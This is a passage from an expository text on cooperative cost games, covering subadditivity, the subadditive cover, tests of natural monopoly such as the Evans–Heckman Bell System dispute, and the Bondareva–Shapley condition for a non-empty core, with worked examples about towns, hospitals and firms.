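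A failure can also come from the way an analyst defines a coalition's task. Béal and colleagues describe players who own points on a transport network and earn 8 for carrying one unit of a good across it, less the cost of the route. Player 1 can earn 3 alone, and players 2 and 3 can earn 4 together. The grand coalition has a cheaper route but earns only 6, which is less than 3 + 4, because the definition gives every coalition one shipment, whatever its size. The two separate groups can send two units along routes that don't interfere with each other, and the network would allow all three players to do the same together. Before concluding that merging raises cost, an analyst should check that the joint group and the separate groups are doing the same amount of work.

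### What it costs to act together

Suppose that towns can share a plant that costs 12, whatever the number of users, and that coordination costs 1 for every pair of members. A group of s towns has s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so it pays

12 + s(s − 1)/2.

When a group of s towns merges with a group of t, they need one fewer plant but create st new pairs of towns. The merger therefore lowers the total cost if st is less than 12, leaves it unchanged if st is 12, and raises it if st is more than 12.

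Ten towns in a single group have 45 pairs and pay 57. In two groups of five, they buy two plants but have only 20 pairs, so they pay 44. The cost per town is lowest in a group of five, at 4.4, compared with 4.5 in a group of four or six. In general, if a plant costs F and each pair costs k, the size with the lowest cost per town is close to √(2F/k), which is 4.9 here.

Towns that join one at a time would not notice the problem. A newcomer to a group of s towns saves the 12 for its own plant and adds s pairs at 1 each, for a net saving of 12 − s. If ten towns form a single group this way, every step saves money, from 11 for the first to 3 for the last, but the final group costs 13 more than two groups of five.

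Allowing groups to split as well as merge helps, but it does not guarantee the lowest total cost. In *Stable partitions in coalitional games*, Apt and Radzik study a procedure in which groups merge or split whenever that improves the total. The procedure always ends, because every step improves the total. But it can end, for example, with a group of six towns and a group of four that pay 27 + 18 = 45. Merging them would cost 57, and splitting either of them would also raise the total. Moving a town from the larger group to the smaller one would save 1, but this is neither a merger nor a split.

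*Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Drèze, 1974) gives several reasons why superadditivity can fail, including coordination costs. Separate groups may do worse together because acting together is difficult, expensive or illegal, or because the players don't want to do it for personal reasons. All of these reasons can be included in the cost table. For instance, if competition law forbids a coalition, its cost is infinite.

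Their list also includes the payments that a merger may require. When the total falls but one group's bill rises, the other group has to compensate it, and such transfers can be illegal or cost money to make. Adding up everyone's bills in a cost table assumes that these transfers are legal and free.

Aumann and Drèze also observe that sharing proceeds can change how people behave. They imagine two independent farmers who merge, share what they earn and then both work less carefully. Suppose each farmer can do extra work that takes effort worth 6 and brings in 10. A farmer who keeps the whole 10 does the work and gains 4. After a merger with equal shares, each farmer would receive only 5 for that work, so both stop doing it. Together they lose 8, so a merger that saves 5 on machinery leaves them 3 worse off. Both would be better off if they both kept doing the extra work, but each gains by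 stopping.

Merging can also change how customers behave. *Chasing Tails* (2026) simulates people who decide whether to join a queue. When they judged a queue by its average wait, pooling did better in every case where demand did not exceed capacity. With five servers and demand 10% above capacity, too many people joined the pooled queue, and the dedicated queues did better. The pooled queue held 26.4 customers, compared with 3.4 in the dedicated queues.

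Merging can also raise the cost of planning. A vehicle with five stops has 60 possible tours, if a tour and its reverse count as one, and a vehicle with ten stops has 1,814,400. Two five-stop groups that plan separately compare 120 tours in total, but a merged group that wants the best single tour has to search through all 1.8 million. Sandholm and colleagues point out that such a search may cost more than the better plan saves or take more time than the group has. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) does not assume superadditivity for the same reason.

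In *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, Sandholm and Lesser (1997) show that the best way to group the agents in this case depends on the price of computation and on how quickly the agents' algorithms improve a plan. They tested the theory on vehicle routing with real data from five dispatch centres, where the problems were too large to solve exactly. Here too the objection has some force, since a merged group could plan for its two halves separately, and merging would then neither raise nor lower the cost. Limited computation makes a game fail subadditivity only when the merged group has to plan for everyone together.

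### When the cost depends on outsiders

So far c(S) has been a single number, which assumes that the cost of serving S doesn't depend on what everyone else does. This often fails when groups use the same resource, as with the two towns that share a well with a limit of 10 units. Each town pays 8 if the other doesn't use the well. If the other has already drawn its 8 units, only 2 are left and the remaining 6 have to come by tanker, so the cost is 2 + 24 = 26.

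Merging the two towns doesn't raise cost, even though the table lists stand-alone costs of 8 and 8 and the merged towns pay 34. Two separate towns that both need water at the same time also pay 8 + 26 = 34. Each stand-alone cost of 8 applies only when the other town doesn't need water, so the two can't be added to get a combined cost of 16.

Competing firms affect each other through the price. *Cartel Formation in Cournot Competition with Asymmetric Costs* (2021) starts from a market in which firms with equal unit costs each choose how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. With suitable units, each of n separate sellers earns 1/(n + 1)², so three firms earn 1/16 each. If two of them merge, the two remaining sellers earn 1/9 each, and the merged pair earns less than the 1/8 its members earned together before. The third firm's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9, although it took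 no part in the merger.

The merged firm could keep selling what its two parts sold before, but it has a reason to sell less and raise the price. This would be profitable if the third firm did not react, but the third firm sells more and takes most of the benefit. The loss disappears if all three merge, since a single seller earns 1/4 and the three separate firms earned only 3/16 in total.

In cases like these an analyst can use a partition function instead. A partition divides all the players into separate groups, and a partition function gives each group a cost or profit for every partition in which it appears. Three players can form seven coalitions but need ten numbers, because each player is alone in two partitions, one in which the other two are separate and one in which they have joined. If a group's number never changes with the arrangement of the others, one number for each coalition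 is enough. Aumann and Drèze also mention using partition functions when a law requires the players to form a minimum number of groups.

Whether a merger is profitable now depends on how the outsiders are organised, so defining a single c(S) requires an assumption about how they will respond. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, compares four such assumptions, which Hart and Kurz introduced in 1983. Suppose that firm 3 leaves a cartel of all three firms. If the other two stay together, firm 3 earns 1/9. If they break up, it earns 1/16. An equal share of the cartel's profit is 1/12, so firm 3 gains by leaving under the first assumption and loses under the second. Any claim that such a game is subadditive should therefore include the assumption used to calculate its figures.

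### The subadditive cover

When merging raises cost only because the table forces a group to act as one, there is a simple repair. Let every coalition divide itself into separate groups in the cheapest way. The cost of doing this is the subadditive cover of the game:

ĉ(S) = the lowest value of c(S₁) + c(S₂) + … + c(Sₚ) over all ways of dividing S into separate groups S₁, …, Sₚ.

Leaving S in one piece is one of these ways, so ĉ(S) never exceeds c(S). For the towns that pay 12 for a plant and 1 for each pair, the cover is as follows.

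| Number of towns | Cost as one group | Cheapest division | Cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 22 | 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 27 | 6 | 27 |
| 7 | 33 | 7, or 3 + 4 | 33 |
| 8 | 40 | 4 + 4 | 36 |
| 9 | 48 | 4 + 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 57 | 5 + 5 | 44 |

The cover is always subadditive, because combining a cheapest division of S with a cheapest division of T gives a division of S ∪ T. A game is subadditive exactly when it equals its own cover. Aumann and Drèze define the corresponding cover for gains, which they note is the smallest superadditive game that never falls below the original. For costs, the cover is the largest subadditive game that never rises above the original. It lowers a coalition's cost only where splitting the coalition saves money.

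Listing every division quickly becomes impractical. Ten players can divide themselves in 115,975 ways, and Sandholm and colleagues put the limit for this approach at about 15 players. It is much quicker to start with the smallest coalitions and work upwards, comparing each coalition's cost with the sum of its two parts' covers for every way of splitting it in two. For ten players this takes 28,501 comparisons, the same number as a full check of subadditivity.

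The cover also changes the total the players have to divide. In the example with demands of 1, 2 and 3, Béal and colleagues argue that the players should share 18.70, the cost of two plants, because they can reach that total by organising themselves better. Sharing 19.40 would charge them for an avoidable mistake. The ten towns should likewise share 44 rather than 57.

The cover is the game in the triviality objection, where merged groups can always carry on as before. Replacing c by ĉ is legitimate only if the law, the contracts and the technology let a coalition operate as several separate groups. A utility that is allowed to run only one plant pays 46 for 6 units, even though the cover of its cost table gives 38.

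For merging to raise cost, the costs of acting together must also arise only within the smaller groups. The ten towns pay 44 only if the two groups of five have no dealings with each other. If all ten negotiate a common agreement and every pair still costs 1, two plants cost 24 + 45 = 69, so sharing one plant for 57 is cheaper.

Finally, the separate groups must be able to achieve their listed costs at the same time. The two towns with one well cannot, so their stand-alone costs must be revised before anyone computes the cover.

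## Testing a cost table or an industry's data

Once every entry in a cost table is right, testing the table for subadditivity is plain arithmetic, though there may be a great deal of it. To count the mergers among n players, put each player into S, into T or into neither, which gives 3^n arrangements. S is empty in 2^n of them and T is empty in 2^n, and the arrangement with both empty appears in both counts, so 3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1 arrangements remain. Each merger appears twice among these, because S with T is the same merger as T with S. The number of mergers to check is therefore

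(3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1)/2.

| Players | Costs to find | Mergers to check | Concavity checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 28,501 | 11,520 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.7 billion | about 50 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 103 trillion | about 117 billion |

A computer that makes a billion comparisons a second can check a cost table for 20 players in under two seconds and one for 30 players in a little over a day. Filling in the table usually takes much longer. If finding each coalition's least cost takes one second, the work takes 12 days for 20 players and 34 years for 30.

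An analyst who knows nothing about where the costs come from cannot skip any of the checks. Suppose that {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} cost 6 each, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} costs 13, and every other coalition costs 10. Merging {1, 2} with {3, 4, 5} raises the total cost from 12 to 13. Every other merger lowers it, because the two groups cost at least 16 apart and at most 13 together. With 20 players, only one of the 1.7 billion checks fails.

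### Shortcuts for large tables

Knowing the structure of the costs can greatly reduce the number of comparisons. If 20 players are interchangeable, only the sizes of the two groups matter, and 100 comparisons are enough. Ten identical large towns and ten identical small ones require 2,075 comparisons. An analyst can also split a cost into parts, such as plants and pipes, and test each part separately. If both parts are subadditive, so is their sum, because the inequalities add.

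Another option is to test for concavity, which is a stronger property but needs fewer checks. For every pair of players i and j and every coalition S that contains neither, the test is whether

c(S ∪ {i}) + c(S ∪ {j}) ≥ c(S ∪ {i, j}) + c(S).

A table that passes all these checks is subadditive. If the members of T join S one at a time, concavity means that each adds no more to the cost than it would add to the cost of only the members of T who joined before it. The amounts they would add without S sum to c(T), so c(S ∪ T) is at most c(S) + c(T). A table that fails may still be subadditive. The hospitals' table fails because a hospital adds nothing to the cost of one other hospital but adds 4 million to the cost of two.

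A single merger that raises total cost shows that a game is not subadditive. One way to look for such a merger is to start with any two separate groups S and T, move one player at a time between S, T and the outside, and keep each move that reduces the saving from merging. If the saving falls below zero, the merger raises total cost. If the search gets stuck before then, the game may still not be subadditive, because a merger that raises total cost may be several moves away.

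Random sampling can show that violations are rare but not that there are none. If 3 in every 1,000 mergers raised cost, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A sample of that size with no violations is good evidence that fewer than 0.3% of mergers raise cost, but with 20 players, 0.3% is more than five million mergers. Random samples also include few of the mergers that form the grand coalition, which matter most in practice. Among 20 players, only 524,287 of about 1.7 billion mergers do so, and a sample of 10,000 contains about three of them. It makes sense to check those mergers separately.

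Errors in the entries can also produce false violations. Two groups that cost 2.4 million each and 4.7 million together save 0.1 million by merging, but in a table rounded to whole millions their total appears to rise from 4 to 5. If the planner can give only a range for each cost, a merger certainly raises cost when the lowest possible joint cost is above the highest possible sum of the separate costs.

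### Natural monopoly

A regulator deciding whether one company should serve a whole market has no cost table. The company's accounts record what it spent on its output, but nobody knows what two smaller companies would have spent on the same output.

The economist William Baumol defined natural monopoly in 1977 as an industry in which production by several firms costs more than production by one. Noam quotes the definition, which equates this condition with subadditivity of the cost function. Ivaldi and McCullough (2001), in *Subadditivity Tests for Network Separation Using a Generalized McFadden Cost Function*, write it as a formula. If C(y) is the least cost of producing a list of outputs y, then

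C(y) < C(y₁) + C(y₂) + … + C(yₖ)

for every way of dividing y among two or more firms.

Sharkey's definition of subadditivity allows one firm's cost to equal the total cost of splitting the output among several firms. Sharkey also distinguishes natural monopoly at a particular total output from subadditivity at every output. With Joskow's cost function 1 + q², an industry can stop being a natural monopoly just because demand grows.

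This condition is about dividing up output, whereas the condition for a cost game is about dividing up players. If each customer needs a fixed bundle of services, merging two groups of customers adds their bundles together, so a cost function that is subadditive at every output gives a subadditive game. Even then, the monopoly may not be able to find prices under which no group of customers would leave.

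### The Evans–Heckman test

The best-known test of this condition came out of the US government's antitrust case against AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone service. AT&T claimed to be a natural monopoly. The economists David Evans and James Heckman, who worked for the government side, had to test that claim with one company's records. Their method, in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (1984), has four steps.

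1. Fit a cost function to the company's records. The Bell data covered the 31 years from 1947 to 1977. They included total cost, the output of local and long-distance calls, the prices of capital, labour and materials, and an index of technology. Evans and Heckman used a translog function, in which the logarithm of cost depends on the logarithms of the other variables and on their squares and products.
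2. Divide one year's output between two hypothetical firms. Each firm first receives the smallest quantity of each service in the data. The firms then share what is left, in proportions that vary in steps of one tenth and can differ between local and long-distance calls.
3. Use the fitted function to estimate what each firm would have spent, and calculate the gain from splitting as a share of the single firm's cost: (C(whole) − C(firm A) − C(firm B))/C(whole).
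4. Find the split with the largest gain. If that gain is clearly above zero, two firms could have done the work for less, and the company was not a natural monopoly at that output.

For example, suppose the smallest output in the data is 1 unit of each service, and in a later year the company produces 4 units of local and 6 of long-distance service. Each of the two hypothetical firms starts with 1 unit of each service, which leaves 2 local and 4 long-distance units to divide. The minimum keeps the hypothetical firms within the range of sizes the company once had. It also limits the test to years in which output of each service was at least twice the smallest in the data. Evans and Heckman applied the test to 1958–1977.

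One cheaper split is enough to reject natural monopoly. Even if no split within the permitted range is cheaper, one outside it could be, so the company may still not be a natural monopoly.

### The Bell System dispute

Evans and Heckman found a cheaper split in every year. The best split would have saved an estimated 13% of Bell's cost in 1958 and 59% in 1976. The 1958 saving was smaller than its standard error of 15 points, but most of the later ones were statistically significant. They concluded that the Bell System was not a natural monopoly. A saving of 59% is hard to believe, though, since it means that two firms could have handled the same calls for 41% of the cost.

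Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, used the same data and translog form but reached the opposite result. Evans and Heckman had used regression, which runs the cost function through the middle of the observations. Charnes and colleagues used goal programming to fit a function that never rises above an observed cost and comes as close to the observations as possible. On their estimates, even the best split would have raised cost in all 20 years, by between 11% and 86%. Their function's average error was 0.64%, against 4.43% for the regression, which overestimated Bell's costs in every year from 1969 to 1977.

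Evans and Heckman (1988) replied in *Rejoinder—Natural Monopoly and the Bell System* that their critics, Charnes and colleagues, had changed more than the fitting method. The critics had not used the correct figures for each input's share of total cost or corrected for serial correlation, the tendency of an error in one year to carry over into the next. The rejoinder compares the largest gain from a split under several versions of the model.

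| How the translog function was fitted | 1961 | 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, as first published by Evans and Heckman | +25% | +45% |
| Goal programming, as published by Charnes and colleagues | −15% | −80% |
| Goal programming with correct cost shares | 0% | +26% |
| Regression without cost shares or serial correction | −105% | −553% |
| Regression without cost shares, with serial correction | +52% | +63% |

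The last two rows differ only in the treatment of serial correlation, yet the estimate for 1975 moves from a loss of 553% to a gain of 63%. The model has 21 coefficients and only 31 yearly observations of cost, and output, prices and technology rose together so smoothly that their effects are hard to separate. Evans and Heckman themselves called the data fragile and uninformative without further assumptions. They saw this as a problem for AT&T, which had to prove its claim.

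Röller (1990), in *Proper Quadratic Cost Functions with an Application to the Bell System*, used a different functional form, a cost function that is quadratic in outputs. Röller required the function to be "proper" over the relevant range, meaning that it meets some basic economic conditions, such as that producing more never costs less. With this requirement, Röller found that the Bell System had been a natural monopoly.

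Evans and Heckman's function does not meet the requirement. Salvanes and Tjøtta (1998), in *A Note on the Importance of Testing for Regularities*, calculated that its marginal cost is negative in most of the region where the test takes place. According to the coefficients in the rejoinder, raising local output 10% above its 1961 level, with long-distance output unchanged, would have lowered Bell's total cost by several per cent. No real network saves money by carrying extra calls. In the 1961 test, splits that gave the two firms similar mixes of calls saved 8% or 9%, while the most lopsided saved 25%.

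This is a strong reason to discount the original rejection. *The Cost Structure of Australian Telecommunications* (Bloch, Madden and colleagues, 2001) lists four Bell studies that checked whether the cost function was proper, and all four found it subadditive. But they all use the same 31 years of data, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. The choice of functional form is also a problem. Ivaldi and McCullough point out that a translog function can't handle a firm that produces none of one service, since zero has no logarithm, while the quadratic form can behave badly when input prices change.

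### Data from many companies

The obvious remedy is to observe companies of different sizes. Shin and Ying (1992), in *Unnatural Monopolies in Local Telephone*, fitted a translog cost function to data on 58 local telephone companies from 1976 to 1983. They concluded that it was "definitely not subadditive", so that splitting up the local companies would bring gains. Wilson and Zhou (2001) used similar variables and found the opposite for 66 local companies in 1988–1995.

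*Economies of Scale and Natural Monopoly in the U.S. Local Telephone Industry* (Sung and Gort, 2000) offers a possible reason for such conflicts. It found that the advantage of a single supplier shrinks as companies grow, and that most companies were already large enough for average cost to be nearly flat. If so, a study's result can depend on which sizes it tests, and small estimation errors can change whether one supplier appears to cost less than several.

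Beresteanu's *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry* examines what cost data can establish without an assumed formula. The data can show whether splitting a company would save money only if the company produces at least twice the smallest output on record for each service. Otherwise, any split leaves at least one firm producing less of some service than every firm in the data. For example, if all the companies in an industry produce between 5 and 9 units, splitting a 9-unit company leaves one firm with at most 4.5 units, and the data include no costs for a firm that small. A translog function would still give an answer, but only by extrapolating from its assumed formula.

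Beresteanu therefore tests for cost complementarity, which means that producing more of one service lowers the marginal cost of the other. The test compares only nearby outputs, so it doesn't need data on very small firms. The 1988–1995 data on local companies are consistent with complementarity between local and long-distance calls, and the effect is larger for small companies. This is a reason to let one company offer both services, but it does not show that one company should serve the whole market.

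Bloch and colleagues fitted a translog function to a longer record for a single company, with Australian data from 1926 to 1991, and allowed the effect of technology to vary between periods. They tested the years from 1943 onward and found that after 1945 a single supplier was no cheaper than two.

### Railways and power networks

The same test has produced conflicting results for railways. Ivaldi and McCullough used a cost function that allows zero outputs to simulate 27,776 ways of splitting US freight railroads in 1978–1997. They had to assume how much of a railroad's fixed cost its two successors would duplicate. The single railroad was cheaper in 69% of the splits if the successors together paid no more fixed cost than the original company, in 99% if they paid a third more, and in 99.9% if they paid twice as much.

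The assumption about duplication matters even more for separating the tracks from the trains. The integrated railroad was cheaper in 5% of cases with no duplication and in 91% with full duplication. The 2001 draft concluded that this separation would not cause a significant loss of efficiency. *Is Railway Transportation Sector a Natural Monopoly* (Yaşar Başkaraağaç and Avcı, 2025) reports that the later version, *Subadditivity Tests for Network Separation with an Application to U.S. Railroads* (Ivaldi and McCullough, 2008), put the loss at 20% to 40%.

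Yaşar Başkaraağaç and Avcı applied the Evans–Heckman test to the Turkish State Railways for 1990–2016, with freight and passenger train-kilometres as the two outputs. They tried 81 splits for each of the 27 years, and the single railway was cheaper every time. Even the cheapest split would have cost 33% more in 1990 and 91% more in 2013. They contrasted this with Cantos-Sánchez (2000), *A subadditivity test for the cost function of the principal European railways*, which found that dividing the larger European companies could save money.

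Four problems weaken the unanimous Turkish result. The hypothetical firms can produce half the smallest output on record, so their estimated costs rely on extrapolating the formula beyond the data. The coefficients that describe how cost changes with output have large standard errors. In 10 of the 27 years, the fitted function implies that the railway would use more energy if energy became more expensive. Two of the three input "prices" are spending per train-kilometre, so they depend on output.

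Yaşar Başkaraağaç and Avcı recommend reuniting the track company with the train company that Turkey separated from it in 2016. Their test doesn't address whether to reunite them, because it compares one whole railway with two smaller whole railways.

Electricity distribution offers better data, because many local companies do the same work at different sizes. In *Scale properties and efficient network structures in the Swedish electricity distribution market*, Söderberg and Vesterberg (2025) studied 171 Swedish companies over 14 years. They estimated economies of scale and then searched for cheaper ways to combine the networks, whereas Evans and Heckman tested hypothetical splits. The cheapest structure they found had far fewer companies and a substantially lower total cost. In a survey, the companies said they had too little financial incentive to merge.

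## Whether cheaper mergers keep everyone together

The Swedish distributors could have cut their total cost by merging, but saw too little gain for themselves. Subadditivity guarantees that the grand coalition is the cheapest arrangement in a cost game, but even if the players can divide the saving however they like, there may be no division that makes every group prefer to stay.

### The grand coalition is the cheapest arrangement

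Suppose the players form separate groups S₁, S₂, …, Sₚ that together include everyone. In a subadditive game, S₁ and S₂ can merge without raising the total. The merged group can then merge with S₃, and so on until only the grand coalition remains:

c(S₁) + c(S₂) + c(S₃) + … + c(Sₚ) ≥ c(S₁ ∪ S₂) + c(S₃) + … + c(Sₚ) ≥ … ≥ c(N).

Splitting the players into separate groups therefore never costs less than c(N). In example B, the three hospitals pay 9 million in total if they all buy together, 10 million if two buy together and the third buys alone, and 15 million if each buys its own machine. Strass derives the same result for games of gains and concludes that we can expect the grand coalition to form, but not necessarily to be stable.

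### Why the hospitals cannot agree

Let the hospitals' cost shares be x₁, x₂ and x₃. Any two hospitals can buy a standard machine for 5 million, so a stable division must satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 5, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 5.

Each hospital appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them all gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 15. The hospitals will therefore pay at most 7.5 million between them. The advanced machine costs 9 million, which leaves 1.5 million that nobody will pay, so the core is empty.

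If the hospitals split the bill equally, each pays 3 million. Hospitals 1 and 2 can pay less by sharing a standard machine at 2.5 million each, which leaves hospital 3 to buy its own for 5 million. Hospital 3 can then offer to share a machine with hospital 1, paying 3 million itself and charging hospital 1 only 2 million. That leaves hospital 2 on its own, and it can make a similar offer. The city spends 10 million at every stage of this bargaining, which has no natural stopping point.

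Subadditivity does not rule this out because it only concerns groups that can exist at the same time. The three pairs cannot, but each can credibly threaten to leave, and together these threats limit what the hospitals will pay.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently found the exact condition for a core to exist. Their condition uses balanced families, which are collections of coalitions with positive weights such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The three pairs of hospitals form a balanced family when each pair has weight ½, since each hospital belongs to two pairs.

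For cost games, the theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if

c(N) ≤ ∑ λ_S c(S)

for every balanced family, where the sum runs over the coalitions S in the family and λ_S is the weight of S.

A split of the players into separate groups is a balanced family in which every group has weight 1. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, therefore describe balanced families as "generalized partitions". They treat each coalition S as an activity that its members can run part-time. Each member gives the fraction λ_S of its time to S, and the weights of the coalitions a player belongs to add up to 1 because the player has to use all of its time.

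In example B, each pair of hospitals would share a machine for half the year at half the price. Every hospital would have a machine all year, for a total of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 million. The hospitals would pay the same total if they could rent fractions of a standard machine. They can't in example B, but the theorem does not require that a coalition can run part-time. If the hospitals had to pay more than 7.5 million in total, some pair would leave.

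The theorem therefore extends the merging argument to fractional splits. Subadditivity ensures that the grand coalition costs no more than any full-time split, but a nonempty core also requires that it cost no more than any part-time split.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses linear programming, the theory of maximising or minimising a linear total under linear constraints. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) credits this route to Bondareva and a short proof with convex cones to Shapley. It starts by looking for the largest total that one can charge the players without giving any coalition a reason to leave:

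maximise x₁ + … + xₙ subject to ∑_{i∈S} xᵢ ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

The grand coalition is one of these coalitions, so the maximum is at most c(N). It equals c(N) exactly when the core is non-empty.

Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value whenever that value is finite. Here the dual assigns a weight to each coalition:

minimise ∑ λ_S c(S) subject to λ_S ≥ 0 and ∑_{S∋i} λ_S = 1 for every player i.

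The coalitions with positive weight form a balanced family. If the shares x satisfy the constraints of the maximisation, then for any balanced family

∑ xᵢ = ∑ λ_S (∑_{i∈S} xᵢ) ≤ ∑ λ_S c(S).

In a balanced family, the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the coalitions' payments equals the players' total payment. If no coalition pays more than its stand-alone cost, that total is at most the weighted sum of the stand-alone costs. When this sum is less than c(N) for some balanced family, the players cannot cover c(N), and the core is empty.

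The other direction follows from the duality theorem, by which the largest total that the players will pay equals the lowest weighted cost of any balanced family. If no balanced family costs less than c(N), there are shares that add up to c(N) and charge no coalition more than its own cost. In example B, both totals are 7.5. Shares of 2.5 each achieve the maximum, and the three pairs, each with weight ½, achieve the minimum.

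### How many families to check

There are infinitely many ways to choose balanced weights, but *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) notes that a finite list of inequalities is enough. The list has one inequality for each minimal balanced family, which is a balanced family that contains no smaller one.

The list quickly becomes very long. In *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, Bludov and Zuev (2025) show that with n players, no minimal family has more than n coalitions, and the number of minimal families approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! as n grows. For 20 players this formula gives a 97-digit number, whereas checking subadditivity takes about 1.7 billion comparisons. With a complete cost table for 20 players, it is much easier to directly solve the maximisation, which has about a million constraints.

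For small games, a list of minimal balanced collections can be useful because it depends only on the number of players. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, generated the list for up to seven players and found that checking games against a ready-made list is faster than solving linear programs.

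### Two, three and four players

With two players, the only minimal balanced family besides the grand coalition consists of the two single players, each with weight 1. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when c({1, 2}) ≤ c({1}) + c({2}), which subadditivity guarantees. If only towns 1 and 2 of example A take part, they share a bill of 17. In the core, town 1 can pay anything from 2 to 14, and town 2 pays the rest.

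Three players have five minimal families besides the grand coalition.

| Balanced family | Weights | Towns | Hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 each | 45 | 15 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1 each | 33 | 10 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1 each | 33 | 10 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 1 each | 33 | 10 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | ½ each | 27 | 7.5 |
| Grand coalition | 1 | 21 | 9 |

In a subadditive game, the four families of separate groups can never cost less than the grand coalition. Only the family of pairs remains to check, and its inequality, multiplied by 2, is

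2c(N) ≤ c({1, 2}) + c({1, 3}) + c({2, 3}).

The towns pass the test because twice their joint cost is 42, which is less than the 54 that the pairs' costs add up to. The hospitals fail because twice their joint cost is 18 and the pairs' costs add up to only 15. Young and colleagues' three municipalities also pass, since their joint cost is 10.6, twice that is 21.2, and the pairs' costs add up to 23.6.

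The three towns with one spring just meet the condition, because the pairs' costs of 1, 1 and 10 add up to 12, exactly twice the joint cost of 6. The core therefore contains only one division, in which towns 1 and 3 pay 5 each and town 2 receives 4. The two neighbours compete for the spare water, so town 2 can charge 5 for it and keep 4 after paying 1 to run the spring.

The shortcut for three players extends to larger games. Bachrach and colleagues cite a theorem from Shapley's 1967 paper, by which a subadditive game needs checking only on balanced families in which every two coalitions have a member in common. To see why, suppose a balanced family contains two separate coalitions S and T, and S has the smaller weight or the same weight. We can take λ_S off the weights of both and give λ_S to their union. Every player's weights still add up to 1, and the total cost changes by

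λ_S × [c(S ∪ T) − c(S) − c(T)],

which subadditivity keeps from being positive. This is an ordinary merger carried out part-time. Each such step also increases the sum of λ_S × (size of S)². If we take the cheapest balanced weights, and among those the ones for which this sum is largest, no separate pair can be left. Any game that fails the Bondareva–Shapley condition therefore also fails it on a family whose coalitions all overlap.

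With four players, 25 merger checks establish subadditivity, and just 11 further inequalities decide whether there is a core. They come from three types of family:

- The four groups of three, with weights of ⅓. There is one such family.
- The three pairs that contain a given player, with weights of ⅓, and the group of the other three players, with weight ⅔. There are four such families, one for each player.
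- A pair such as {1, 2} together with {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, with weights of ½. There are six such families, one for each pair.

### From concave to subadditive

Every concave cost game has a nonempty core in every subgame, and every cost game with this property is subadditive. A subgame includes only the members of some coalition, and each group of them has the same cost as in the original game.

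A concave game has a core. If the players join one at a time, in any order, and each pays the amount it adds to the cost, the payments add up to c(N). When a member of a coalition S joins, the players already present include every member of S who joined earlier, and perhaps others. By concavity, the new member adds no more to the cost than it would if only those earlier members of S were present. Summing over S shows that its members together pay at most c(S), so no coalition gains by leaving. Every subgame of a concave game is also concave, so it has a core by the same argument.

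If every subgame has a core, the game is subadditive. Let S and T be separate coalitions and take shares x in the core of the subgame with players S ∪ T. Then

c(S ∪ T) = ∑_{i∈S} xᵢ + ∑_{i∈T} xᵢ ≤ c(S) + c(T).

In example A, the towns can join in the order 1, 2, 3 and pay 14, 3 and 4. Town 1 pays for the whole plant, but no group can do better by leaving. Airlines that share a runway also form a concave game, since an aircraft that needs 200 metres more runway than a small group has may need less extra runway, or none, when it joins a larger group.

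Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, studied the corresponding games of gains, called convex games, and showed that their cores have an especially regular structure. In 1981, Tatsuro Ichiishi proved a converse, that a game is convex if the shares from every joining order are in the core. For costs, this means a game is concave exactly when every joining order gives stable shares.

This can fail even when every subgame has a core, as in Borm and colleagues' example of three villages. If the villages join the network in the order 2, 3, 1, they add 12, 3 and 6 to the cost. Villages 1 and 2 would then pay 18 together, although they could build their own network for 16. Shares of 10, 6 and 5 for villages 1, 2 and 3 are stable, however, so the game has a core even though it is not concave.

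The hospital example shows that a subadditive game need not have a core. A subadditive game can also have a core but contain a subgame without one. Shapley and Shubik give a four-player example in terms of gains. In a version with costs, a player alone costs 1. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 also cost 1 together, but a pair that includes player 4 costs 2. Any three players cost 2, and so do all four. Charging each player ½ is stable. If player 4 leaves, the other three still have to pay 2, but each pair could pay just 1 on its own. A stable division could therefore collect at most 1.5 from the three players, so none exists.

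Shapley and Shubik also prove that the games with a core in every subgame are exactly those that arise from markets in which traders exchange divisible goods for money and each extra unit of a good is worth no more to a trader than the one before. The hospitals' game is not one of these games because X-ray machines are not divisible.

Bangachev and Weinberg (2023), in *q-Partitioning Valuations*, define a series of conditions that range from subadditivity to a core in every subgame. They consider cost games in which adding a player never lowers the cost. For a given q, their condition requires stable shares for every coalition and every way of grouping its members into at most q "cities", each of which acts as a single player. This is equivalent to subadditivity when q = 2, and to every subgame having a core when there can be as many cities as players. The conditions become strictly stronger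 as q rises. Subadditivity therefore guarantees stable shares between two blocs that each stay united, but does not guarantee them among three separate parties like the hospitals.

### A core without subadditivity

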